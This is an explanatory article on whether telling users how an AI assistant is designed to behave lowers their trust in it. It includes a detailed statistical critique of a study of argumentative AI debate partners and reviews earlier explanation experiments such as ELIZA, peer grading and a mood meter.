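# Does telling users how an AI assistant is designed to behave lower their trust in its abilities?

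## Trust, perceived ability and the kinds of disclosure

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text and discuss ideas in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. Developers decide much of how an assistant behaves, including how readily it agrees, when it criticises and what it refuses. They do this through training, through written instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts, and sometimes through a second program that supervises the model. The result is the assistant's behavioural design, which users rarely know about unless someone tells them.

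Suppose a student uses an AI assistant to prepare for a debate, and its first message reads "I am designed to push back on your ideas." The student learns nothing about how good the pushback will be, but may still come to think the assistant is less able. In *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*, Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported a fall of this kind among undergraduates, though they stated it more firmly in the abstract than in the tables. Even a solid result would not show whether the fall harmed the students, which depends on what "trust" and "able" mean.

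### What trust consists of

Much of the research on trust in machines uses concepts from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They reduced many earlier accounts of what makes someone seem trustworthy to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good apart from any profit, and integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

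Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague may be highly skilled and have a spotless reputation but feel no particular attachment to the junior, who might then hesitate to admit a mistake. A kind colleague who doesn't know what to tell whom could accidentally ruin the junior's career. The three judgements can therefore differ for the same person. Ability also varies by task, so a fine analyst may be the wrong person to telephone an important customer. For this reason, Mayer and colleagues add "to do what?" to the question "Do you trust them?"

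Ability, integrity and benevolence were meant to describe people, and goodwill is a stranger idea when applied to an assistant than to a colleague. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, and matched each quality to a kind of information about the machine. Performance, or what the machine does and how reliably, corresponds to ability. Process, or how it works, corresponds to integrity. Purpose, or why someone built it, corresponds to benevolence. In their account, the machine has no intentions of its own, but its designers did. A user who judges an assistant to be well-meaning may therefore be judging the company behind it as much as the software.

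A single disclosure can change one of these judgements without changing the others. If users learn that the maker of a shopping assistant earns a commission on whatever it recommends, the assistant's perceived benevolence should fall, but they have no reason to think it knows less about washing machines. If they learn that a tax assistant gets one question in four wrong, its perceived ability should fall, but this gives them no reason to doubt the maker's motives. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that users may think an assistant inside a social-media page is capable and still be unsure whether it follows acceptable principles or serves their interests, and that a single overall trust score can hide the difference. For example, the score might not change if perceived benevolence rose and perceived ability fell by the same amount.

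The assistant that announces its pushback is a harder case, because the announcement seems unrelated to ability. *Trustworthy Transparency by Design* (Zieglmeier and Pretschner, 2021) describes transparency in technology as informing users about a system's function and how it works, which covers purpose and process but not performance. Such a disclosure can still affect perceived ability, because people don't treat the three kinds of information separately. Lee and See argue that people infer how well a machine will perform from how it works, and how it must work from what its designer wanted. Trust suffers when those inferences conflict with one another or with what people see the machine do.

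Theory alone does not settle whether our student will think the assistant more or less capable after learning that the developer told it to object. Mayer and colleagues note that a strong system of control can stop trust from developing, because colleagues attribute a person's good conduct to the controls. By the same logic, a student who knows that the developer ordered the objections may stop reading them as signs that the assistant has spotted a flaw. The student would then think the assistant less capable, even though the objections were word for word the same. But in another of their examples, employees begin to doubt a manager's integrity after a decision that seems inconsistent with earlier ones, and the doubt goes away once they learn that the order came from above. Similarly, an assistant that keeps contradicting its user may look obstinate or confused, and then look more competent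 once the user knows it was designed to contradict them.

### What users say and what they do

Someone who rates an assistant lower on a questionnaire may go on using it exactly as before. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, the willingness to take a risk on someone, from the act of taking that risk. For machines, the attitude is usually called trust and the behaviour reliance. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, since people tend to do the work by hand when they rate their own skill highly and the machine's poorly, and to hand it over when they doubt themselves.

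People's trust in AI doesn't always match how much they rely on it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who said they had little trust in AI, citing its made-up facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

Researchers measure trust and reliance differently. They usually measure trust with rating scales. According to a review by Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, they measure reliance through behaviour: how often people comply with a system's recommendations, how long they take to decide, and what they delegate. But counting accepted recommendations can mislead, because a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system scores well without exercising any judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for users who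 can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Few studies measure appropriate reliance. Their search returned 729 results, and only 22 papers met the screening criteria, which included having an objective measure of it.

### When lower trust helps and when it hurts

Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed an Airbus A320, and the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and then ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually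 do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is undertrust (Lee and See call it "distrust"), which can lead to disuse. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

In a hypothetical case, a user working alone answers 75% of questions correctly and follows the assistant only if they believe it does better. A disclosure then lowers the user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy.

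| Assistant is truly right | User's estimate before | User's estimate after | What the user does | User's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 95% | 88% | keeps following | stays at 85% |
| 85% | 95% | 70% | stops following | falls from 85% to 75% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | stops following | rises from 60% to 75% |

In what follows, *u* is the user's own accuracy, *a* is the assistant's true accuracy and *b* is the user's estimate of *a*. The user scores *a* when *b* is above *u*, and *u* otherwise. Lowering *b* changes the user's score only if *b* falls from above *u* to below it, and the change is then *u* − *a*. This is a loss of 10 points where the assistant was more accurate than the user and a gain of 15 where it was less accurate.

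Here, a user's estimate can become more accurate without improving the result. In the top row, the estimate goes from 10 points too high to 3 points too high, but the user does no better. In the bottom row, the user makes the right choice while still overrating the assistant by 10 points.

The example assumes that users know how accurate they are. Suppose instead that a user is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 90%. If the disclosure in the top row lowers their estimate of the assistant from 95% to 88%, they stop following it and their accuracy falls by 10 points, although the same disclosure is harmless for a user who isn't overconfident.

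It also assumes that the user either always follows the assistant or never does. Real users can decide case by case, and they can gain a lot by doing so. If the assistant is right 85% of the time, the user is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 3.75% of questions (0.15 × 0.25). A user who could always pick the better answer would be right about 96% of the time. A general opinion of the assistant, high or low, is not enough to achieve this. Knowing which questions it tends to get wrong would help, which is why Lee and See want trust to be specific to particular functions and situations as well as right on average.

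Some uses don't fit the arithmetic. A debating argument can't be checked against an answer key. Health questions often have a right answer, but Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that people may lack the medical knowledge to check what they read, so the decision they face is whether to ask an assistant at all.

### Kinds of disclosure

"Transparency" covers several different messages, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. The table sorts them by what the user learns. The last column gives the judgement that each message bears on most directly, based on Lee and See's mapping, though users may also draw inferences that extend the effect to other judgements.

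| Kind | What the user learns | Sample sentence | Bears most directly on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design disclosure | How the developers mean the assistant to behave, and why | "I am designed to push back on your ideas, so that you test them." | Integrity, and benevolence through the stated reason |
| Purpose disclosure | The goal that the assistant pursues | "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." | Benevolence |
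| Identity disclosure | That an AI is talking, or made the content | "You are chatting with an AI chatbot." | None of the three; it depends on what the user already thinks of AI |
| Accuracy disclosure | How often the system is right, or where it fails | "This assistant answers about three in four tax questions correctly." | Ability |

The wording for purpose and identity comes from notices that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed to people in Britain. An assistant can also disclose its identity on request instead of in a standing notice. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues for this approach, in which a user who asks "Are you a human?" gets a plain answer such as "Yes, I'm an AI assistant". The accuracy disclosure most people have seen is "AI can make mistakes", which Zhou and colleagues cite as a common product warning. This minimal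 warning gives no error rate and doesn't indicate where the errors lie, so a reader can't tell from it whether to revise the worked example's 95% down to 88% or to 70%.

These kinds of disclosure overlap. The purpose notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used also quoted the chatbot's instructions and listed its methods of persuasion, so it was partly a design disclosure. A design disclosure that gives the reason for the design ("so that you test them") is partly a purpose disclosure. Explanations of how a system arrives at an output, such as the rule behind an essay grade, resemble design disclosures because both are process information, but they explain a particular result rather than how a developer wants an assistant to behave in general. When an experiment finds an effect, it helps to check which of these messages its participants read.

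### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments on disclosure often report their results as an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned their study, a pilot had shown a standard deviation of 24.5 points on a 100-point attitude scale, so a difference of 3.7 points came to a *d* of about 0.15. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower group about 56% of the time. At 0.8, this rises to about 71%.

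Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it removes what mattered in the worked example, where users stand relative to the point at which they stop following advice. If users' estimates of an assistant have a spread of 5 points, a drop in the average from 95% to 88% is a very large effect, a *d* of 1.4, yet hardly any of those users would act differently. A *d* of 0.2 could change many decisions if many users are close to the point at which they stop following advice.

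## The experiment that told students how their AI partner was designed

Tanprasert and colleagues studied whether students benefit from an AI partner that argues with them. Their last question was about disclosure, and they report the results in one paragraph of their findings. They started from constructive controversy, the teaching theory that students understand a topic better if they confront a disagreement and resolve it together. In this theory, good partners share a goal, criticise ideas instead of people, and change their minds when the evidence goes against them.

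The researchers recruited 148 undergraduates through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and excluded four who had not followed the instructions. The remaining 144 were about 25 years old on average, and 135 of them had used a chatbot or similar tool before. Each student prepared for an imaginary debate twice in one sitting, with a different AI partner each time. The student picked a side on a question such as "Is stealing ever permissible?", discussed it with the partner by text, wrote up three arguments, and then filled in questionnaires. Each round took about 22 minutes, not counting the questionnaires.

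### Two partners, two levels of disclosure

Both partners ran on GPT-4, which the researchers accessed in the second half of 2024. Both played an undergraduate who personally disagreed with the student but had to help the team win.

The "unregulated" partner received this brief once, at the start, with no further steering. In pilot runs, its behaviour depended heavily on the student. It argued back harder and harder if the student argued, but might never object if the student simply asked for the next argument.

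The "regulated" partner had two extra parts. Before the chat, a separate run of the model wrote a backstory for the character, including core values and a formative event, to give it reasons for disagreeing. During the chat, another run read the transcript and predicted whether the conversation would have too little or too much conflict four turns later. The partner then received a note, supposedly from the course instructor, with instructions to keep pushing back if the prediction was too little conflict, or to back down and let its teammate persuade it if the prediction was too much. The steering made a large difference. When the researchers later ran the same check on the unregulated partner's conversations, it marked 98.8% of the turns as having too little conflict.

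Half the students, the "transparent" group, read a description of each partner's expected behaviour and its purpose before they met it. The researchers asked them to keep the description in mind during the task. The other half, the "opaque" group, did not read it. Everyone knew that the partners were AI. All students also read in the instructions that their teammates might personally disagree with them but had orders to help anyway, so even the opaque group knew a little about the design. The experiment therefore compares telling students a little about the design with telling them more.

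After each round, students rated five statements about the partner's ability to find and manage information, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each began "The peer agent helps me", and they ended:

- explore diverse perspectives on the topic
- compare different perspectives on the topic
- dive deeper into the topic
- identify key criteria in evaluating the arguments
- organize the arguments into an outline

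These five questions are about the help students received, so a student who thought the partner very capable could still give it a low score for outlining because it spent the time arguing. None of them covers whether the student trusts the partner, believes what it writes or would act on its advice. Even a clear fall in scores would therefore reflect perceived ability on a narrow set of tasks, not trust.

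### The abstract against the tables

Tanprasert and colleagues write in the abstract that "design transparency lowers learners' perception of agents' abilities", and in the conclusion they extend this to "all learners". But in the findings they report "no main effect of disclosure across all participants" and describe different effects in two types of student. "Efficiency-driven" students wanted control and quick progress, and tended to give the partner tasks. "Curiosity-driven" students liked a challenge and spent more of the conversation arguing.

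The table below gives figures from the paper's appendix for the estimated difference in rating between students who read the descriptions and students who didn't, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if disclosure had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| The partner helps me... | "All" | Efficiency-driven | Curiosity-driven |
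| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| explore perspectives | −0.04 (1.00) | −0.04 (1.00) | −0.78 (0.043) |
| compare perspectives | −0.67 (0.28) | −0.68 (0.17) | −0.46 (0.35) |
| dive deeper | −0.42 (1.00) | −0.40 (0.49) | −0.70 (0.10) |
| identify criteria | −0.67 (0.14) | −0.63 (0.07) | −0.53 (0.23) |
| organize arguments | −0.10 (1.00) | −0.12 (1.00) | −0.33 (0.77) |

All the differences are negative, which is the best support for the headline claim, but only one is significant. Curiosity-driven students who had read the descriptions gave lower ratings for exploring diverse perspectives, a moderate difference (*d* of roughly 0.6). No significant result supports extending this finding to "agents' abilities" in general, across all learners.

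The "All" column is odd because an average over all students should fall between the averages for the two types, which would put the first row near −0.4. The reported value is −0.04, and in the appendix it matches the efficiency-driven figure to four decimal places (−0.0362). The other rows are also close to the efficiency-driven column.

The likely reason is the way the statistical model codes its categories. Under a common scheme called treatment coding, one category of each variable serves as the baseline. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) explains that each coefficient then compares another category with that baseline rather than with the overall average. If a model also allows the effect of disclosure to vary by partner and by type of student, its disclosure coefficient describes only the baseline partner and the baseline type. The "All" figures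 fit this pattern and appear to describe only efficiency-driven students rating the unregulated partner. If so, the paper contains no estimate of the average effect on all 144 students. If the "no main effect" in the findings rests on this column, it would then be no better supported than the fall reported in the abstract.

The same coding affects the other two columns, whose figures apply to the unregulated partner. Adding a second coefficient, the interaction, gives the effect on ratings of the regulated partner. For efficiency-driven students, the average difference across the five questions is −0.38 for the unregulated partner and +0.03 for the regulated one. For curiosity-driven students, the average difference is closer to zero for the regulated partner, but still negative.

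### One significant result among many

If disclosure has no effect, a single test at the 0.05 threshold gives a false alarm one time in twenty. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The study had ten tests of disclosure on the ability questions (five questions for each of two types of student), and 24 outcomes in all.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Tanprasert and colleagues report using it, but apparently for only three tests at a time. Their test statistic for the significant result (t = −2.487 with 128.7 degrees of freedom) corresponds to an uncorrected p of 0.0142, and three times that is 0.0425, the figure in their appendix. Each model has three coefficients, one for disclosure, one for the partner and one for the interaction, so the correction did not cover the five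 questions or the two types of student. Multiplying by ten to cover them gives 0.14, which is not significant.

The Bonferroni correction is overly strict when questions overlap as much as these do. The margin of error on the −0.78 is about ±0.6 points, so the true difference in that group could be anywhere from −0.2 to −1.4. With so few students, a fall of less than about three-quarters of a point could not have reached significance, so the other nine results don't rule out an effect of disclosure on those ratings.

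All ten results are negative, but that doesn't add much evidence because the same students answered all five questions. A student who came away mildly annoyed would probably rate the partner lower on every question, so a single general impression would show up five times.

### Sorting students after they had read the descriptions

A more serious problem is that what students were told about their partners may have affected which of the two types they were assigned to. The researchers derived the types from the chat logs and students' closing comments, using both their own reading and an algorithm that groups similar cases. In one of the algorithm's clusters, students spent 70% of their turns arguing or defending a position. In the other, they spent 40% of their turns this way and asked for evidence three times as often. Half the students had read how their partners would behave before they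 wrote any of these chats or comments. Learning that a partner is supposed to push back, and why, gives a student a reason to argue with it, and students who argue more are more likely to be classified as curiosity-driven.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but if researchers then divide people by something the treatment could have changed, they are comparing different kinds of people. The resulting bias can go in any direction and be of any size. Nearly half of the 75 political science experiments they reviewed, all from leading journals, contained this mistake.

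We can check whether it happened here by using the published coefficients to work out how many students of each type were in each group. On one questionnaire item, students rated how strongly they felt they owned the outcome. Answers are whole numbers, so the average change from one partner to the other must be a whole number divided by the number of students.

| | Efficiency-driven | Curiosity-driven |
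| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not read the descriptions | −1.3696 = −63/46, so 46 students | −0.8077 = −21/26, so 26 students |
| Read the descriptions | −0.7000 = −21/30, so 30 students | +0.0952 = 4/42, so 42 students |

Some of these fractions would also fit other group sizes (−0.7000 could be −7/10), but no other combination adds up to 144. The rows total 72 each, as they should, and the columns total 76 and 68, each one student away from the 77 and 67 that Tanprasert and colleagues report.

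Of the students who had not read the descriptions, 64% counted as efficiency-driven, compared with 42% of those who had. If the researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Disclosure probably moved some students, perhaps around 16, from the efficiency-driven type to the other.

That could be enough to produce the headline result without anyone thinking less of the partner. Suppose that students who are curious by temperament rate the unregulated partner 6 for exploring perspectives, and everyone else rates it 4. Reading the description changes nobody's rating, but it leads 16 of the others to argue more, so they count as curiosity-driven. The curiosity-driven average is then 6 among students who did not read the descriptions and (26 × 6 + 16 × 4) / 42 = 5.24 among students who did. That is a fall of 0.76, compared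 with 0.78 in the study. The efficiency-driven average is 4 in both groups, a difference of 0, compared with −0.04 in the study.

The two-point gap between the types is invented and large, and a smaller gap would explain only part of the fall. But the published figures are not enough to rule this explanation out, and the same problem affects any attempt to combine the two columns. The coefficients average to a fall of about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale across both types, both partners and all five questions, and reclassified students could account for much of that too.

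### Weaker arguments

The experiment also scored the strength of students' written arguments out of 10, a measure that doesn't rely on their opinions of their partner. Among efficiency-driven students, those who had read the descriptions scored 1.45 points lower (adjusted p = 0.018). Curiosity-driven students showed almost no difference. Each of the three arguments could earn four marks: for being relevant, connecting evidence to claim, anticipating a rebuttal and answering it. A difference of 1.45 points is therefore between one and two marks out of twelve.

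Tanprasert and colleagues trace the loss mainly to missing rebuttals. They suggest that students who know the contradictions are deliberate may accept them more readily, and so feel less need to counter them. If so, disclosure can make people worse at a task by making them more comfortable with the assistant. But because of the coding, the 1.45 applies only to work with the unregulated partner. With the regulated partner, the estimated loss is about half that, 0.72. If the students' mistake was to stop resisting pushback, the loss should be larger with the regulated partner, which pushed back more.

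Reclassification could also explain the fewer rebuttals. If disclosure moved the more argumentative students out of the efficiency-driven type, the 30 who remained were those least inclined to argue, and they would probably have written fewer rebuttals whatever they had read.

### When the assistant is built to disagree

Most people expect a chatbot to do what they ask, but in this experiment the regulated partner often argued instead. When one student asked it for examples to support a point they had both just agreed on, it questioned the point. Students marked more of its messages as "too contradictory" than the other partner's. Knowing that it was designed to argue could therefore count in its favour.

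The appendix has some signs of this. Efficiency-driven students who had read the descriptions rated the regulated partner 0.52 points higher for identifying key criteria, and the unregulated partner 0.63 points lower. Tanprasert and colleagues present this as disclosure improving perceptions of the regulated partner, but their test found only that the 1.16-point difference between the two effects (the interaction) was significant. The 0.52-point rise could still be noise. Ratings of the partner's rationality followed the same pattern, rising 0.38 points for the regulated partner and falling 0.35 for the unregulated one. Both types of student also tended to see the regulated partner as sharing their goal more after reading about it, though those interactions were not statistically significant.

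The split by type weakens these results as much as it weakens the headline finding. Still, they are at least as strong as the evidence for a general fall in perceived ability, and they suggest instead that disclosure may help an assistant designed to disagree, compared with one that mostly goes along.

Little other research exists to check this against. Brender, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *More Correcting or Confounding?*, built an AI arguing partner for a real course and describe the role of arguing peer as underexplored. Some people want such a partner. Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) took the question in their title, *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, from their interviews with 18 office and other knowledge workers about getting perspectives from AI agents. In Tanprasert and colleagues' study, 56 of 67 curiosity-driven students preferred the regulated partner, while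 efficiency-driven students enjoyed the unregulated one more and felt more in control with it.

### What the students read

The description of the regulated partner covered specific behaviours, while the description of the unregulated partner explained only how it would support the student towards a common goal. Any difference between the effects of the two descriptions could therefore come from the partner or from the amount of detail, and the experiment cannot separate them. The largest falls in the ratings were for the unregulated partner, which students had read less about.

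The vaguer description may also have led to disappointment. It told students that the partner would support them, but the partner was instructed to disagree with their position. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) describes a similar problem in studies of AI-assisted decisions, where researchers often tell participants how accurate a model is and then show them cases in which its accuracy is different. This conflict makes it hard to draw conclusions from what participants do. A low rating here might be a reaction to the partner, the description, or the mismatch between them.

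The researchers asked students to keep the description in mind, whereas real users mostly skim a notice and forget it, so the experiment probably tested a stronger form of disclosure than an app would deliver. Tanprasert and colleagues also acknowledge that the descriptions could have created demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to behave as they think the researchers expect. This may be a smaller problem than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with more than 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. Keeping each student in a single disclosure group also made the comparison harder to guess. But a student who doesn't know the hypothesis can still use the description as a checklist for judging the partner, which is more or less what the researchers had asked students to do.

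Students also had only one session with a kind of AI partner that was new to them, so they had no time to work out how to use it well. The model was already dated in 2024 and is far behind what students use now. The experiment can't show whether a stronger model would argue well enough that a description of its design hardly affects how capable it seems, or would follow its instructions more closely and so match the description better.

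### The advice, and a test that needs no new students

Tanprasert and colleagues write that disclosure can harm the learning process, but that students need a basic understanding of an agent's principles to work with it effectively. They recommend telling students beforehand how the agent is likely to respond to different requests and strategies. For the regulated partner, that might mean warning students that it will try to finish discussing one argument before moving on to the next. This is still design disclosure, but in the form of instructions for use. It sounds sensible and would have spared some students a good deal of frustration, but no group in the experiment received it.

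Tanprasert's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Agent persona design for engagement in virtual dialogic learning environments*, also covers a project on collaborative partners and the disclosure of their strategies. Its abstract does not mention a fall in perceived ability, but it had to summarise three projects and had little room for detail.

The experiment only weakly supports the hypothesis that telling students how an AI partner is meant to behave makes them find it slightly less helpful, perhaps more so when the partner is an ordinary cooperative one. The obvious next test requires no new participants and would compare all 72 students who read the descriptions with all 72 who did not, using the average of the five ability questions, separately for each partner and without sorting students by type. That would keep the benefit of random assignment and need only one test per partner.

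## Explaining how a system works, from essay grades to social chatbots

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a computer program that imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn it into a reply. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum observed that once someone explains a program in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away" and the onlooker thinks "I could have written that". He wanted the paper to change how readers saw ELIZA in this way.

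His remark is an early statement of the demystification hypothesis, which holds that explaining how a system works lowers people's opinion of it because they had imagined something cleverer. The hypothesis predicts that opinion will fall most among people who know least about the technology, since they have the most left to imagine. It also predicts that opinion will fall whether the system has just performed well or badly.

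ELIZA was unusually easy to demystify because a reader could follow its rules completely, and they were much simpler than its conversation suggested. Nobody can explain a large language model that fully in a paragraph, and people can still find one amazing after hearing that it learned patterns from a huge volume of text.

### People who know more about AI

Some surveys fit the hypothesis. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually more open to using it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need human qualities.

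That sounds like Weizenbaum's point, but it concerns AI's appeal rather than its perceived ability. Less knowledgeable people tended to rate AI as less capable but were keener to use it. If explanations work by removing awe, they could make an assistant less appealing without making it seem less able.

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The 46 students who said they understood how language models work rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5 on average. The other 69, who said they did not or were unsure, averaged 3.35. The difference (*d* of about 0.3) was only just significant (p = 0.049). Trust differed more by frequency of use, averaging 3.43 among frequent users and 2.85 among infrequent users.

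Both findings are correlations, so neither shows that explaining AI to someone lowers their trust. One student Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist. Students with technical training may be more likely to run checks like this. If so, the bad references would have lowered their trust, and their understanding of the mechanism might have played little part. The survey also recorded only whether students thought they understood language models, and did not test their understanding.

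### Explaining an error or a bad grade

Experiments can separate the effect of explanation from everything else that comes with technical knowledge, and one of the best-known early ones found that explanation raised trust instead of lowering it. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked people to decide whether a soldier was hiding in a photograph of terrain, with help from an automated detector. People trusted the detector at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained that it looked for human-like shapes and might err because shadows sometimes have them. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, including in cases where neither was warranted.

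When the detector makes a mistake on an easy photograph and users don't know why, they may think the whole device is broken. If they know that misleading shadows cause such mistakes, they can expect them only on photographs with those shadows. In principle this should help users work out when to ignore the detector, but here it made them trust it more in general.

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested explanations on 103 students in an online course who were waiting for real grades. Students marked one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to allow for harsh or careless markers. One group saw only their grade, a second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third saw all of this plus the individual marks from their classmates and the calculation. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less. The short explanation restored their trust,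 but adding the marks and calculation lowered it again. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference.

This suggests a second mechanism, expectation mismatch. When a result surprises people, they look for a reason, and their opinion of the system depends on whether the explanation supplies one. If so, explanations should raise trust after a disappointing result and do little after an expected one. How much users know about AI should matter less than whether the result matched their expectations.

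The harm from the fullest version is harder to explain. Students who saw the raw marks may have found something new to object to, such as a classmate who had scored them far below the rest. If so, the problem was what the extra information revealed, and a longer explanation without the raw marks might have been harmless.

### A mood meter that coloured its words

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built the E-meter, a web page that judged whether a user's writing was positive or negative. They chose mood because people know how they feel, whereas Kizilcec's students could not easily say what grade they deserved. The E-meter scored individual words, using the 600 that best predicted mood in an earlier collection of diary entries. It was crude, with an average error of about 16 points out of 100.

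Everyone wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a meter's dial moved between red and green. In the transparent version, the page also coloured each word by its score, which revealed nearly everything about how the meter worked.

Springer and Whittaker first watched 12 students use the meter. One student, who at first saw only the dial, called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the coloured words, the same student began making excuses for it, saying that it had rated a sentence about a best friend getting arrested as positive because of the words "best friend". Another student had assumed that the meter compared the number of positive and negative words, but the colours didn't fit that assumption. The paper's title quotes this student.

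A second study randomly divided 41 people between the two versions. Springer and Whittaker measured expectation mismatch as the gap between how positive users felt their writing was and how positive they thought the meter had judged it to be. Among users who saw only the dial, a larger gap went with much lower ratings of the meter's accuracy (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who saw coloured words, the correlation was −0.18 and not significant.

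The coloured words lowered perceived accuracy when the dial had matched the user's own view and raised it when the dial had been far off. According to the published coefficients, the effect was a fall of 1.4 points for a user with no gap, and it rose by 1.06 for each additional point of gap. Users with a gap above about 1.3 therefore thought better of the meter when they could see the words. (The published p-values fit better if two of the coefficients, each together with its standard error, have swapped places. That would make the fall 1.7 points and move the crossover to 1.6.)

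Users who lost confidence often pointed to single words. One had written "I was not thrilled", and the meter counted "thrilled" as very positive. Users who saw only the dial could still be satisfied, because errors like this could cancel out.

These figures are rough because the groups had only 23 and 18 people. The experiment also has a version of the sorting problem from the peer-agent study, because users reported the gap after they had used the meter. The coloured words could have changed what they wrote or how they judged it, and 17 of the 41 said they had altered their writing to influence the reading. Adding this to the statistical model made no significant difference, but users with small gaps may still not be comparable across the two versions.

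If the pattern is real, the fall in perceived ability was mostly justified. A user whose single text happened to get a sensible reading could not have known that the meter ignored context until the colours showed it. The rise among users with bad readings is harder to justify. They had seen the meter fail and became more forgiving of it, as Dzindolet's participants did with the soldier detector.

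Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had 100 people try both versions of the meter. People expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using both. The paper recommends showing simplified feedback first and the details later, partly because this hides potential errors while users form a working idea of the system. This might keep users' opinion of the system's ability high, but only by delaying evidence that should lower it.

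*Transparency and trust in artificial intelligence systems* (Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner, 2020) also found that transparency can reduce trust. Participants could use a machine-learning tool's advice while classifying texts, and the researchers varied how much information came with that advice. As with the mood meter, people could read the text and judge it themselves. This may partly explain the negative results, since readers can notice when a tool relies on the wrong word but can't easily tell whether a grading algorithm has correctly adjusted for a harsh marker.

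### A chatbot that seemed cleverer once explained

An experiment by Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023), in *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that demystification does not apply to chatbots generally. They expected an explanation to lower the perceived intelligence of a social chatbot, one that offers companionship instead of doing a task, but perceived intelligence rose slightly.

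The researchers recruited 914 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants watched videos of three text conversations between a user, Casey, and a fictional chatbot, Neo. The researchers adapted these from real exchanges with commercial chatbots, choosing awkward ones. In one, Neo tells Casey, "I can see what you see." In another, Neo tries to console Casey about a dead grandmother and makes things worse.

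Half of the 733 people who knew that Neo was a chatbot first read an explanation of how it worked. It described how Neo was trained on a large volume of language, how it was trained to recognise emotions from words and emojis, and how it used what Casey had told it. Whether the researchers introduced Neo as an "AI friend" or an app had no significant effect on any of the ratings.

People then rated Neo's social intelligence on statements such as whether it showed the right emotion at the right time. On a four-point scale, the average was 3.21 with the explanation and 3.13 without. The difference is a *d* of about 0.1, or roughly 0.15 on the weighted score that Xu and colleagues used for their main test (p = 0.02). People who had read the explanation also found Neo a little less creepy and a little more appealing. None of these effects would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction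 for the four main outcomes. Still, the researchers had predicted that the explanation would lower perceived intelligence, so the rise is unlikely to come from analyzing the data in a way that favored their prediction.

The stronger statistical result is that the explanation raised perceived social intelligence more among people who knew little about AI (p < 0.001 for the difference). Under the demystification hypothesis, this group should have been the most disappointed.

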